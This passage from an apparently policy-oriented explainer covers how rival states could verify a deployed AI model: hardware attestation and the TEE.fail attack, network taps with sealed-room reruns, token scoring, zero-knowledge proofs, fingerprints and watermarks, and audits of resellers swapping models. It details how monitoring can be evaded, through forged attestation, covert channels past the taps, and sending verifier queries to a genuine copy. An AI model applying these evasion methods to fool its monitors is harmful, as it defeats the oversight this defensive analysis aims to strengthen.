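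Even a small hidden share can matter. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second, 1 percent of the capacity is 10^17 operations a second. At that rate, A would need 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. Gloria Z calls this gap between one deployment and the whole chip "the gaping hole in this plan". B could demand a report from every GPU and compare the declared work with its own measurements of power and network traffic, but nobody yet has a settled design to account for all the computing in even one known data centre.

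The few decisions that B fears most need far less computing than that, and A could do it on a handful of undeclared servers that send no reports. Attestation also doesn't cover what ministers do with M's advice.

### When the prover owns the building

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published TEE.fail, an attack on the TEEs in current Intel and AMD server processors. An attacker with access to the server fits a device between the processor and its memory and recovers secret keys from the traffic, SecurityWeek reported. These include the keys that sign attestation reports. With one of them, A could sign a report listing all of M's hashes while the server ran another model. The attack also undermines the protection on Nvidia's GPUs, which depends on the processor's TEE. The 2024 trial with Anthropic used this combination of AMD and Nvidia technology.

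AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, because physical attacks are outside the scope of its product. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). After an earlier attack of this kind, Intel recommended keeping servers in secure premises and choosing cloud providers with independent physical security, according to The Hacker News (2025).

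Chipmakers do fix other flaws. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for a different flaw that also requires physical access to exploit. When researchers showed in 2026 that a cloud operator could infer private data by watching how a TEE uses shared parts of the processor, Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) advised programmers on how to prevent this in software.

The manufacturers' position is defensible for ordinary cloud customers, who mainly fear a hacker or a dishonest administrator. Locked cages and cameras make it hard for either to attach a device to a server unnoticed. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that physical access is exactly the threat TEEs exist to guard against. His objection is hard to answer between rival states, because A owns the building, employs the guards and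 can take a server to a laboratory for as long as it likes.

Intel's advice suggests a remedy. Here, independent physical security would mean placing seals, cameras or inspectors that B trusts around the servers that run M. Arms inspectors have long experience with such measures, which would make it harder for A to tamper with a server once it was sealed. But A would have to let foreigners or foreign equipment into the rooms where it keeps its most sensitive computers. B would also need to know that nobody had extracted the keys before the seals went on.

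### Whose chip is it?

Sealing the building doesn't protect against the chip's manufacturer. Gloria Z explains that anyone who can certify keys as the manufacturer does could produce valid reports of any measurement, without having a chip. Intel, AMD and Nvidia, the manufacturers in the leading systems, are all American.

A single chip manufacturer can't easily satisfy both the prover and the verifier, because each fears a manufacturer that answers to the other. Suppose the United States is the prover and runs its model on Nvidia's GPUs. China, as the verifier, would have to trust that the US government had not obtained Nvidia's certification keys, by secret order or theft, and used them to forge the GPUs' reports. If China were the prover and used the same GPUs, American inspectors could trust the keys more, but China would have reason to fear a hidden feature that leaked its weights. If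 China moves its models to its own chips, as it is trying to do, American inspectors will have to rely on a Chinese manufacturer's keys.

Spreading the trust over several keys could reduce the problem. A report might need signatures from two chips, one designed in each country, so that a forger would have to defeat both. Each country would then have to accept its rival's chip in its servers, though that chip could be a small one that only measures and signs.

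Another way is to publish the designs. Gloria Z lists several projects that produce open security chip designs, including OpenTitan and Caliptra, and notes that some are used in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Rivals already rely on the same cryptographic formulas and Linux kernel because each can inspect them in full. They could also study a published chip design, but showing that a factory followed it is much harder, and outsiders still can't see most of the manufacturing process.

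### Good enough to begin with?

In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026), who also worked on the Oxford report on verification, thinks that today's TEEs are "probably enough to get us started" with commercial models of low to medium sensitivity. Manufacturers did not design TEEs to withstand great powers, and Harack thinks it might be foolhardy to bet that the United States or China could not break them. For state secrets, Harack suggests that the two sides build a secure data centre together and use it to check the work each has done elsewhere.

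A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that rivals will never trust the same chip. Neither side expects present TEEs to hold against a determined state, but they disagree about whether anyone can build one that would. Open designs offer some hope, but nobody has yet shown two hostile governments a finished chip that both would accept.

How much a matching report should reassure B today depends on who might be cheating. Suppose B thinks there is a 10 percent chance that somebody has swapped M, and an honest machine passes the check 99 percent of the time. If the likely culprit is an employee or contractor who could forge a report only 1 percent of the time, a match lowers B's estimate to about 0.1 percent. If it is A's government, which could forge one 80 percent of the time, the estimate falls only to about 8 percent. These figures are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend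 on their exact values.

A report that fails to match is useful in either case, because A has little reason to fake a failure. It would alert both governments to a careless update or an unauthorised change, and xAI's and Anthropic's troubles suggest that these are common. This is a good reason to install attestation early, especially since demand for private AI services already pays for much of the engineering. But to protect itself against A's government, B needs evidence that doesn't depend on A's chips, such as a record of the data leaving the servers and a rerun of the same calculation on hardware that B trusts.

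## Can a rival check the running model without trusting its chips?

With attestation, B has to trust a chip that sits in A's building. B could instead record the data entering and leaving A's servers, and later repeat some of the work on its own equipment. If M's weights produce the recorded answer from the recorded question, B has evidence that doesn't depend on what A's chips report.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how two hostile states could check each other's running models without trusting the chips. The paper is a working draft from MIRI, and Cankaya invites readers to point out mistakes. The design relies mostly on parts that companies already sell, so the two sides could fit it to existing data centres within weeks or months. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept it only if it costs less than 10 percent, and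 ideally less than 1 percent, of the price of the hardware it monitors.

### One answer, from the cable to the sealed room

Suppose an official in A's government asks M whether to send the fleet into a disputed strait, and M advises keeping it in port. The question reaches a group of a few hundred AI chips through a fibre-optic cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A *network tap* on that cable copies all the traffic. Cankaya's tap has fixed circuits and runs no software that an attacker could alter. It hashes the traffic in small groups of packets without interpreting it, so it treats M's advice the same way as the file transfers and maintenance commands in the same stream.

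B receives only the hashes. A splitter in the fibre gives A the same hashes, and A recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic to check that B's device sends nothing else. The device could still hide a message in the timing or colour of its light pulses. To prevent this, A converts the signal to electricity and back to light, and B's device checks that the conversion hasn't changed the contents. A keeps the traffic and logs what each stretch of hashes covers.

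At any later date, B can pick hashes at random and demand the data behind them. A feeds that data into a sealed room inside its own data centre, along with M's weights and the settings needed to repeat the calculation. The room contains at least three small computer clusters with different hardware and software, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, reassembles the question and answer, and runs the question through M again. It can also compare the hash of the weights with the one from B's inspection. The verdict leaves the room only if the clusters agree. If nothing is wrong, it need only contain the hashes that B asked about.

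The check can work even if the fast chips inside a cluster are untrustworthy. A small, simple computer passes the question to an ordinary GPU but withholds the answer that A has claimed. A sabotaged GPU therefore can't copy the answer and can match it only by doing the calculation.

Screening software in the room could also read M's daily briefings, which A won't let B read, and report only whether they break an agreed rule. Cankaya suggests using language models as inspectors, although text in the traffic might manipulate them. These inspectors could catch an instruction to favour war, but they would have more trouble with a false report that B has mobilised, because nothing in the room shows whether it is true.

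If A can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the audit outright. If the rerun gives a different answer, or the clusters disagree, the two sides have to investigate. A mismatch could come from cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, so Cankaya wants them to agree in advance on a procedure for telling accidents from cheating. They also need to limit the number of failures allowed, because B could cause them deliberately and leak one bit of A's secrets each time.

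### Chips that only one side trusts

Another approach is to build a chip that both sides trust. Under proposals for *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* (FlexHEGs), each AI chip would share a tamper-resistant enclosure with a small processor that monitors the chip's work and blocks anything against the rules. The guarantees are "flexible" because the two states could update the rules together. Unlike taps, which can only help B detect a violation afterwards, such a device could prevent one.

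Cankaya recommends giving much lower priority to processors that two rivals would both trust. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the pattern of chemical impurities in its silicon, a change that is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both parties to a treaty could trust, but have failed with anything beyond extremely simple circuits.

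In Cankaya's design, the only parts both sides must trust contain no logic. A fibre splitter, for instance, can be two strands of glass fused together, which either side can examine under a microscope. The sealed room has a precedent in CIVET, an arms control system that analyses radiation readings from a nuclear warhead on simple hardware both sides can inspect, and shows the inspectors only a "go" or "no-go".

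Cankaya adds an optional check on what a server holds in its memory. In a *memory challenge*, B's device requests a randomly chosen piece of data that A claims is there and times the reply. Reading it from local memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching it from another server takes one or two microseconds. B could use this test to check that M's weights are loaded. It could also have A fill a server with random data, leaving no room for a hidden model. Filling the working memory takes tens of minutes, and filling the disks takes hours. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has used such timing to tell one server's memory from another's over a network.

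### Why reruns differ

Even if nobody cheats, a rerun can give a different answer, because computers round their results and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 1,000 and 4 to get 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A GPU divides long sums among many small units, and how it groups the numbers depends on the chip, the software and how many requests it is processing together.

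These differences are tiny, but occasionally one changes which token the model picks, and then the rest of the answer can change too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers in 1,000 runs on the same prompt, even though it was set to always choose the most likely token. B would therefore keep accusing an honest A if it insisted on identical text, but if it accepted any similar text, A could run a compressed or altered copy of M.

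### Scoring the gap between tokens

Karvonen and colleagues' method, DiFR (short for "divergence from reference"), removes most of the legitimate variation. A model gives each possible next token a number called a *logit*. A common sampling program adds random noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a *seed*, a starting number that determines all the random numbers. If A and B use the same seed, they get the same noise, and their results should differ only because of rounding.

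B puts the question and A's whole answer through the model in one pass, which is several times faster than writing the answer again. For each token, it calculates

score = (ℓ_v + *T* × g_v) − (ℓ_c + *T* × g_c).

Here *c* is the token that A claims M produced, and *v* is the token with the highest total in B's rerun. A token's logit is ℓ and its noise is g. The *temperature*, *T*, controls how much the noise counts. If *c* and *v* are the same token, the score is zero.

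Suppose *T* is 1, "wait" has a logit of 5.0 and noise of 0.2, and "strike" has a logit of 4.1 and noise of 0.6. The totals are 5.2 and 4.7, so M should have written "wait". If A's record has "strike", the score is the difference, 0.5. A rounding error usually swaps only tokens whose totals are nearly equal, so its score is close to zero. B averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with the range it has measured on honest runs.

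Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, generating about a million tokens in each configuration. In honest runs, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. When they compressed a model's weights to 4 bits, the scores separated it almost perfectly from the original within 300 tokens. (The AUC, a measure of separation on which 1 is perfect, exceeded 0.999.)

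A second version needs only 2 tokens for the same result. It compares *activations*, the intermediate numbers inside the model, after a random projection has condensed them into a short list. But activations can't show that the model chose the words. A minister could type a paragraph, and A could run it through M and record genuine activations. The token scores would expose this, because M with the agreed seed would almost certainly have written something else. B therefore has good reason to use both checks and to make sure that A can't choose the seed. Otherwise A could try different seeds until M recommended what A wanted.

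Small changes are harder to catch. A slightly altered model often picks the same token as the original more than 95 percent of the time, so the evidence builds up slowly. For the 30-billion-weight model, the standard score failed to detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when the honest runs came from several kinds of GPU. M's most serious answers may be too short to provide much evidence. If its advice on an ultimatum runs to 50 tokens, the token scores may leave B unsure about the answer it most wants to check.

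### Matching every bit

B could verify a short answer if the rerun matched exactly. In a June 2026 paper, Cankaya listed what a verifier must know to reproduce a model's numbers and found that most of the apparent randomness disappears once A logs this information. Cankaya ran the same prompts repeatedly on rented Nvidia GPUs, using ordinary software without special settings. When everything on the list stayed the same, from the type of chip to the number of requests processed together, the results matched to the last bit, even on different physical chips of the same type.

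Of these conditions, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. Changing it usually altered the results, but changing the contents of the other requests never did. So the only extra thing A has to log is the number of requests at each step of the calculation, and A doesn't have to slow M down.

B doesn't need A's type of chip either. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how several Nvidia GPUs round numbers. In one test on a small model, Qwen3-4B, it predicted about 71 million intermediate values in one part of the network with every bit correct. It also reproduced complete passes through the model on short inputs.

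The exception is software that lets parallel units add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. That order changes from run to run, so the result cannot be reproduced from any log. Cankaya found such operations only in some programs for models that store their weights as small integers. These operations made Moonshot AI's model Kimi-K2-Thinking impossible to reproduce exactly in these tests. A treaty could require A to use other software, which exists for at least some of these integer formats.

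The emulator also doesn't yet cover *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Most leading models now have this design. The emulator failed on some short inputs on Nvidia's H100, when Nvidia's software switched to a proprietary program. Somebody would have to repeat the work for Chinese chips before the United States could use the emulator to check a model in China.

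The computing power needed is less of a problem. Rerunning 3,200 answers a day from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take about three server processors, counting only the raw arithmetic, and Cankaya expects emulation to require at least ten times as much computing. If A misreported 0.1 percent of its answers, a day's checks would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one misreported answer.

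### Proofs instead of a sealed room

A has a reason to refuse the whole arrangement, because equipment that B trusts would handle M's weights in the sealed room. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, A could show B that M produced an answer, and B's equipment would have no access to the weights. A first commits to the weights. For each answer that B selects, A then produces a file that B can check against the commitment. B learns that the calculation was correct but nothing else about the secret numbers in it.

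*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs work. The prover writes the model's calculation as a huge set of equations in whole numbers. Many of them state that a very long sum has a certain total, because multiplying large tables of numbers involves adding up many products. A procedure called *sumcheck* tests such a claim in rounds. In each round, the verifier supplies a random number, the prover replies with a simple formula, and the number of terms left to check halves. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds, and a prover with a false total has only a tiny chance of passing them all. For functions that are awkward to write as sums, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in an agreed table.

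Checking a proof takes little computation, but making one takes a lot because the prover has to account for every intermediate value in the model's calculations. Computers also do the arithmetic used in these proofs far more slowly than the low-precision arithmetic that AI chips are designed for. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens.

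Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve and suggested that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described the other system and compared the two.

| System | Model | Speed on one GPU | Hides the weights? | What a proof covers |
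|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Yes | One pass through the model |
| FlashProve | 401 billion weights, about 16 billion used per token | About 111 tokens a second | Yes | One token, by default |
| Sable | 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No | A whole reply |

Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token, though part of the speedup comes from a newer GPU. Proving with Sable still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve.

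Neither system fully meets B's needs. According to Solberg, FlashProve does not check random sampling or detect when a reply has been cut short. If M wrote "Strike, unless B withdraws", A could show B only "Strike". Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops, but its proofs gradually reveal the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model.

Both systems' proofs also apply to a whole-number version of the model, which doesn't always behave like the original. When both versions pick their most likely token, their choices differ at about 14 percent of positions for Sable and 7 to 9 percent for FlashProve. A would therefore have to run the whole-number version in its data centres, and B would have to inspect that version. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) offers a way to avoid this, with proofs that cover models as companies normally run them, including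 random sampling, and keep the weights and prompts secret. If it withstands attack, it would suit B better than Sable or FlashProve.

### An audit with 100 chips

B doesn't need a proof of every answer. Cankaya works through an example with 200,000 chips that handle about 17 billion requests a day, using zkLLM's speed. A sets aside 100 chips for making proofs. A day has 86,400 seconds and each proof takes 803, so one chip can make about 108 proofs a day and 100 chips about 10,800. If B picks the requests at random and every proof succeeds, the 3/*n* rule from random testing gives

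3/10,800 ≈ 0.028 percent.

B can then say with 95 percent confidence that less than 0.028 percent of that day's requests broke the rules. It checked one request in 1.6 million, and the proofs used 0.05 percent of the chips.

With a trillion weights, M is about 77 times larger than the model in this example. For a model 100 times larger than the example, Cankaya assumes ten times as many chips, or 1,000, because the computation zkLLM needed grew roughly with the square root of a model's size. That extends the trend well beyond the models on which anyone measured it. If computation grew in proportion to size, the larger model would need 10,000 chips, or 5 percent of the total. Faster proof systems would reduce either figure. Sable could make 10,800 proofs a day with about a dozen chips for the smaller model it was tested on, but within two days it would exceed the 20,000 proofs that are enough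 to leak a secret model.

A limit of 0.028 percent is tight for a rule about ordinary use, but it still allows almost 5 million violations a day, which is very loose for the decisions that B fears most. If A sent a dozen questions a year to another model on these servers, the audit would have roughly a 1 in 130,000 chance of selecting even one of them.

B should therefore ask for a proof or a rerun for every important decision and keep checking the rest at random. A few dozen extra checks a year would add almost no work. But A would have to say which answers it had acted on, and even a perfect proof that M gave the advice doesn't show that A consulted nobody else.

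### Traffic that bypasses the taps

All of this assumes that data can reach or leave the servers only through a tapped cable. A could try to bypass the taps with radio signals or small fluctuations in the power supply, which Cankaya considers the hidden channels with the greatest capacity. Filters, shielding and jamming would weaken them. Cankaya thinks keeping such channels below a few thousand bits a second is much more realistic than eliminating them.

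That would stop most large-scale cheating, since a hidden training run or a heavily used secret AI service has to move a lot of data. It wouldn't stop a short conversation, because at 1,000 bits a second, a page of 3,000 characters takes only 24 seconds to send. A second model on the monitored servers could advise A's ministers through such a channel if A could also hide the memory and computing time it used. Memory challenges would make that harder.

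Taps are also useless at a data centre that B doesn't know about, and Cankaya's design relies on other methods to find such sites. To attack the system at known sites, A could practise on a private replica and use only the attacks that worked.

Several parts still exist only as designs or prototypes. The taps need a filter that removes hidden messages from the headers and timing of packets, and the most advanced one so far runs on a reprogrammable switch that a state might tamper with. Nobody has settled how to install the taps and power them securely. Engineers also don't know how much of a data centre's ordinary traffic they can reproduce exactly, and A could hide data in the traffic they can't reproduce.

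Field trials have barely begun. In mid-2026, Amodo said it was still building its pilot, which combines network taps with DiFR on one rack of Nvidia H200 GPUs, and it gave no results. Lucid Computing's test site, which has racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, was already operating. The government-funded team that attacks the site has the final say over the test plan. Neither project puts one state's equipment in a room with a rival's secret weights, the step A is most likely to resist.

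## Can outsiders tell from its answers which model is deployed?

Suppose A refuses both the network taps and the sealed room, and allows B only to send questions to the deployed system and read the answers. Computer scientists call this *black-box* access. Most customers of AI companies have only this kind of access, and some suspect that they are paying for one model and getting another, so researchers have developed a range of tests they can use to check. B could use the same tests if it first collected enough of M's answers in the inspection room to compare with the deployed system's.

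Outsiders can't tell which model is deployed by asking it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) used the system prompts to tell three models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba that they were Meta's Llama, and the models generally identified themselves as Llama.

### Comparing many answers at once

A single answer proves little, because a model's wording is partly random. A *distribution test* therefore compares a batch of answers from the deployed system with a batch from a reference copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, had models continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text and took about ten continuations of each snippet from both sides. They lined up pairs of continuations of the same snippet and counted the positions at which both had the same token. The test statistic is

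*a* + *b* − 2*c*,

where *a* is the average count for two continuations from the reference copy, *b* the average for two from the deployed system, and *c* the average for one of each. If both sides run the same model, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If *a* and *b* are both 12 and *c* is 9, the result is 6. To find out whether chance could explain a 6, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random batches, recalculate, and repeat this a thousand times. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles reach 6, the tester concludes that the models differ.

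With these small batches, the test's median detection rate was 77 percent for compressed and watermarked versions of five models. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps. In one case, Gao and colleagues trained the model on computer code, and the change was still visible in how the model continued encyclopedia articles. This is encouraging for B, which has to worry that training M on military logistics will change its behavior on other subjects.

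The test can also react to trivial differences. Zhu, Ye and colleagues found in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) that the test flagged one company's copy of a Mistral model every time because the service dropped the space at the start of each answer. The flagging rate fell to 21 percent once they put the space back.

Their own test needs only one answer per question from the deployed system. For each of 100 everyday questions, the reference copy writes 100 answers. The tester scores every answer, including the deployed system's, by how far down the reference copy's list of likely next tokens each chosen token stood, then notes where the deployed system's answer ranks among the others. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so about ten of the deployed system's 100 answers should fall in each tenth of the ranking. If 30 fall in the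 top tenth, something has changed. The test reliably detected hidden instructions to ignore safety rules, but it almost always missed 8-bit compression of two of the three models. It also requires a working reference copy, so B would have to return to the inspection room for each new set of questions.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests a service by asking its model to pick a letter, number or colour from a list. Each model picks some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. The test asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the tallies with 1,000 stored answers per question from the real model. For four models studied closely, it was right more than 99.5 percent of the time, counting both services that ran the claimed model and services that had completely replaced it.

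### A fingerprint made of mistakes

A *fingerprint* is a naturally occurring pattern in a model's answers or weights that identifies the model. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found one at the edge of what a model knows. Most models agree about famous facts, and no model answers consistently about very obscure ones. But a model answers some questions between these extremes the same way every time, sometimes wrongly, and another model is unlikely to repeat all its mistakes. An audit using these questions has four steps.

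1. The auditor has the real model propose obscure numerical facts and turns them into short questions.

2. The auditor asks each question again under different settings and keeps those that always get the same answer, right or wrong. A further filter can remove questions that a cheap model answers in the same way.

3. The auditor puts the remaining questions to the real model once more, counts how often it departs from its recorded answers, and calculates a cautious upper limit for that rate.

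4. The auditor puts the questions to the suspect service and counts the mismatches. The service fails if an honest one, even at the upper limit, would produce so many less than 5 percent of the time.

For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, this left 224 questions, and the model's answers differed from its own record on 1.3 percent of them. The cautious limit is about 4.4 percent, or ten mismatches, and a service fails at 16 mismatches. One reseller's "Sonnet" mismatched on 43.8 percent of the questions.

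Across 16 models, the method caught all 155 swaps that could have saved a reseller money or trouble, and raised no false alarms in 16 trials on honest services. Sixteen trials without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 17 percent, by the arithmetic used earlier for random testing. Another 28 trials in September 2026 also raised no false alarms, which lowers the limit to about 7 percent if all 44 trials were independent. Fang and colleagues then varied the system prompt, temperature and background documents supplied with the questions. Their method still made no errors in 90 trials, while Gao and colleagues' test flagged 29 of 30 honest services.

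For a customer, those 29 alarms are false, but B might not consider them false, because the manifest fixes M's system prompt and sampling settings, and an unannounced change to either would break the agreement. A fingerprint that stays the same under any system prompt can't detect changes to the prompt. It may also fail to distinguish M from a closely related model, since the two would probably share most of their factual errors. B would therefore do better to use both kinds of test and investigate when they disagree.

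Other fingerprints can help identify the substitute. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) takes a service's answers, has 27 candidate models answer or continue from the same material, and looks for the closest match. Its first choice was right 80.6 percent of the time, while a random guess would be right less than 4 percent of the time. But the method could not identify a secret model that A had trained for itself, because that model would not be among the candidates.

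Promising results can also disappear on new models. Many services report how many tokens a customer's question contained. Two models that divide text into tokens in the same way should produce the same counts, apart from a fixed difference for hidden instructions. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, Chen (2026) tested in August whether matching counts could show that two models belong to the same family. Chen used half of 24 pairs of models to choose a cut-off score, then tested the same cut-off on the other half.

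The method made no mistakes on the first 12 pairs. Six of the other 12 produced too little data to judge, mostly because services limited the number of requests or left out the counts. The remaining six included four related pairs, and the method recognised two of them. Coverage and sensitivity were both 50 percent, but with only four related pairs, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 15 to 85 percent. If B and A ever write such a test into an agreement, they should first try it on models that the test's designers have never seen.

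### What audits of resellers found

Researchers have used these tests on real services, and many failed. In the table, an "endpoint" is one model as one service offers it.

| Audit | What it covered | Endpoints that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Meta's Llama models at nine companies, summer 2024 | 11 of 31 |
| Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models* | OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models at three unofficial resellers | 11 of 24 |
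| Fang and colleagues | Six models from five developers at six resellers | 7 of 28 |

The failures in the first row may not be fraud, since compression or a faulty setting would also change the answers. The second audit found stronger signs of substitution. Two resellers' "GPT-5" had the fingerprint of GLM-4, a small Chinese model that anyone can download. Zhang and colleagues found that 187 academic papers had used such resellers, so readers can't be sure which model produced the results. In the third audit, six of the seven failures were Claude models. Some platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. The cheaper version failed on five of seven platforms, and the more expensive version failed on one of seven.

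Zhang and colleagues also set up honest and dishonest services to measure how often their tools were wrong. Their fingerprinting tool, LLMmap, wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest services and missed 5 percent of swaps. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly flagged about 5 percent of honest services and missed about 19 percent of swaps.

A service can pass an identity check and still behave very differently from the model it is supposed to be, which should worry B more than the swaps. In the audit, all three resellers' versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint, but they answered about 37 percent of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with 84 percent for Google's own service. The audit could not establish why.

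### Marks added on purpose

A *watermark* is an identifying mark that someone deliberately builds into a model's weights or behaviour. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, described an early method for weights. The owner draws up a secret table of random numbers, *X*. Bit *j* of the mark is 1 if

*X*_j1 × *w*_1 + *X*_j2 × *w*_2 + … ≥ 0,

and 0 otherwise, where the *w*'s are averages of the weights in one layer. If the secret numbers for a bit are 1.2, −0.5 and 0.8 and the averages are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum is 0.13 and the bit is 1. During training, an added penalty pushes the weights until every sum has the sign the owner wants. This does little harm because a large network can do its job about equally well with many different sets of weights. An image-recognition network made errors on about 8 percent of pictures with or without a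 256-bit mark.

The mark survived fine-tuning and remained complete after Uchida and colleagues removed 65 percent of the network's parameters to compress it. But the networks were small and classified tiny images, so the results are weak evidence about a model with a trillion weights. The experiments also left out *merging*, which means averaging the weights of two related models. If A averaged M with a related, unmarked model, each sum would become the average of the two models' sums, and a bit would flip wherever the unmarked model's sum had the opposite sign and a larger magnitude.

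Only someone with the weights can read such a mark. An owner can make a mark that shows in the answers by fine-tuning the model on secret pairs of questions and answers, which creates a backdoor that serves as a label. The model might learn to reply "forty brass keys" when someone asks what the heron keeps under the ninth stair. Later training can overwrite such pairs. According to Chen, more recent methods aim to make marks and fingerprints that withstand further training and compression. An owner can also leave the model unchanged and search for odd questions to which it already gives distinctive answers. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, point out that fingerprints of this kind work even for a model already in circulation, when it is too late to add a watermark.

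### When the owner is the suspect

Researchers designed these tools for an owner who suspects a thief or a customer who suspects a reseller. Both have advantages that B lacks. The owner has the original model and knows the secret mark, while the thief doesn't know which questions will reveal it. A thief who wants to make money also has to answer members of the public, so the owner can pose as one of them. The customer can get reference answers from the model's developer, who has no reason to help a reseller cheat. The reseller cheats to save money, so every request it sends to the real model reduces its profit.

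In a treaty, the party under suspicion is A, the model's owner. A built M, knows every mark in it, controls the room where B collected its reference answers, and runs the system that B is questioning. A also decides how B's questions reach that system, so it could send them all to a genuine copy of M while sending the defence ministry's questions to a different model. Every test described above would then correctly report a match, because M did write the answers B received. Better statistics or more questions would not help, since none of B's questions would reach the model the ministry uses.

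Cai and colleagues describe the commercial version of this trick, in which a provider screens incoming questions for likely tests, answers those with the advertised model, and uses a cheaper one for everything else. They also mixed two models at random. When 20 percent of the answers came from a compressed version, Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance. Cai and colleagues concluded that users have no software method that reliably catches a determined provider, and that trusted execution environments offer the most robust protection.

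Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no cryptographic security against a service that recognises its questions perfectly, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested theirs against an opponent who knows how it works. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) shows that fingerprints can also be imitated. A does not need to imitate one, because it can use the real M to answer B.

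A also needs to divert far fewer requests than a reseller. Fang and colleagues asked every question twice, and to catch a service 95 percent of the time, they needed it to send between 15 and 34 percent of requests to a budget model. For substitutes closer in quality to the original, the share had to be between 22 and 55 percent. A reseller that diverted much less would save little money. But A only needs to divert its dozen most serious questions a year, or about one request in six million if M handles 200,000 a day. And since A isn't trying to save money, it can run M at full scale for everyone else.

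A watermark wouldn't help either, because A could add the same mark to any other model. For B to add a secret mark of its own, A would have to let a rival alter its most important model, and A could then look for the mark by comparing the file before and after. Even if the mark stayed secret, A could send B's questions to the marked copy and use an unmarked model elsewhere.

A could also make testing harder without lying. Cai and colleagues note that several companies removed or restricted an option after researchers used it to reconstruct models' internal probabilities. A could cite security and limit B to short answers and a few hundred questions a day. Half of Chen's second batch was unusable for similar reasons, although nobody was trying to obstruct the study.

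### What the tests are still good for

B should still run these tests, because they cost almost nothing. Miao and colleagues' 250 questions cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, depending on the model, plus at most 96 cents to collect the reference answers. Fang and colleagues' audit cost about 67 cents for GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model they tried, so a daily check would cost less than $250 a year. These checks would mostly catch accidents, such as an engineer at A loading the wrong version of M. They would also give B a record of how M normally answers, and a sudden departure from it would be a good reason to demand a rerun on trusted hardware.

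B would learn more if A couldn't tell which questions came from B. Zhang and colleagues did not warn the resellers about their audit, because a warning could have changed what the services delivered. If M also serves the public or tens of thousands of A's officials, B could have its questions sent from ordinary accounts. Zhu and colleagues' test suits this because it uses everyday questions and asks each only once. Fang and colleagues' questions can easily be replaced and reworded. A would then have to run M for every ordinary user or accept a real risk of exposure. This covers M's everyday work, which matters if B is worried about thousands of small decisions on trade or border control, but not the war cabinet's questions, because A writes those itself and knows that none come from B.

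The tools work best on leaked copies of M, because A is then an owner looking for a thief, which is the use their designers intended. B has reason to help, because a third country that stole M could retrain it to be more aggressive, and B would then face a version of M that it had never inspected. If investigators get the suspected copy's weights, they can compare them directly with M's, and Shao and colleagues report that such comparisons are almost always right. If they can only ask the model questions, the evidence is weaker, but secret pairs of questions and answers could still reveal that it was copied from M.

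Uchida and colleagues suggest marking each recipient's copy of a model differently, so that the owner can tell whose copy leaked. A might want this for the copy in the inspection room, because B's experts spend weeks there with A's most valuable file. But a separate mark would change the weights and therefore the hash, so B would be inspecting a file that A doesn't run. If A put one mark into M before the inspection and used that file everywhere, the hashes would match, but the mark could no longer show which copy had leaked.

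## What happens to verified goals when the model is trained further?

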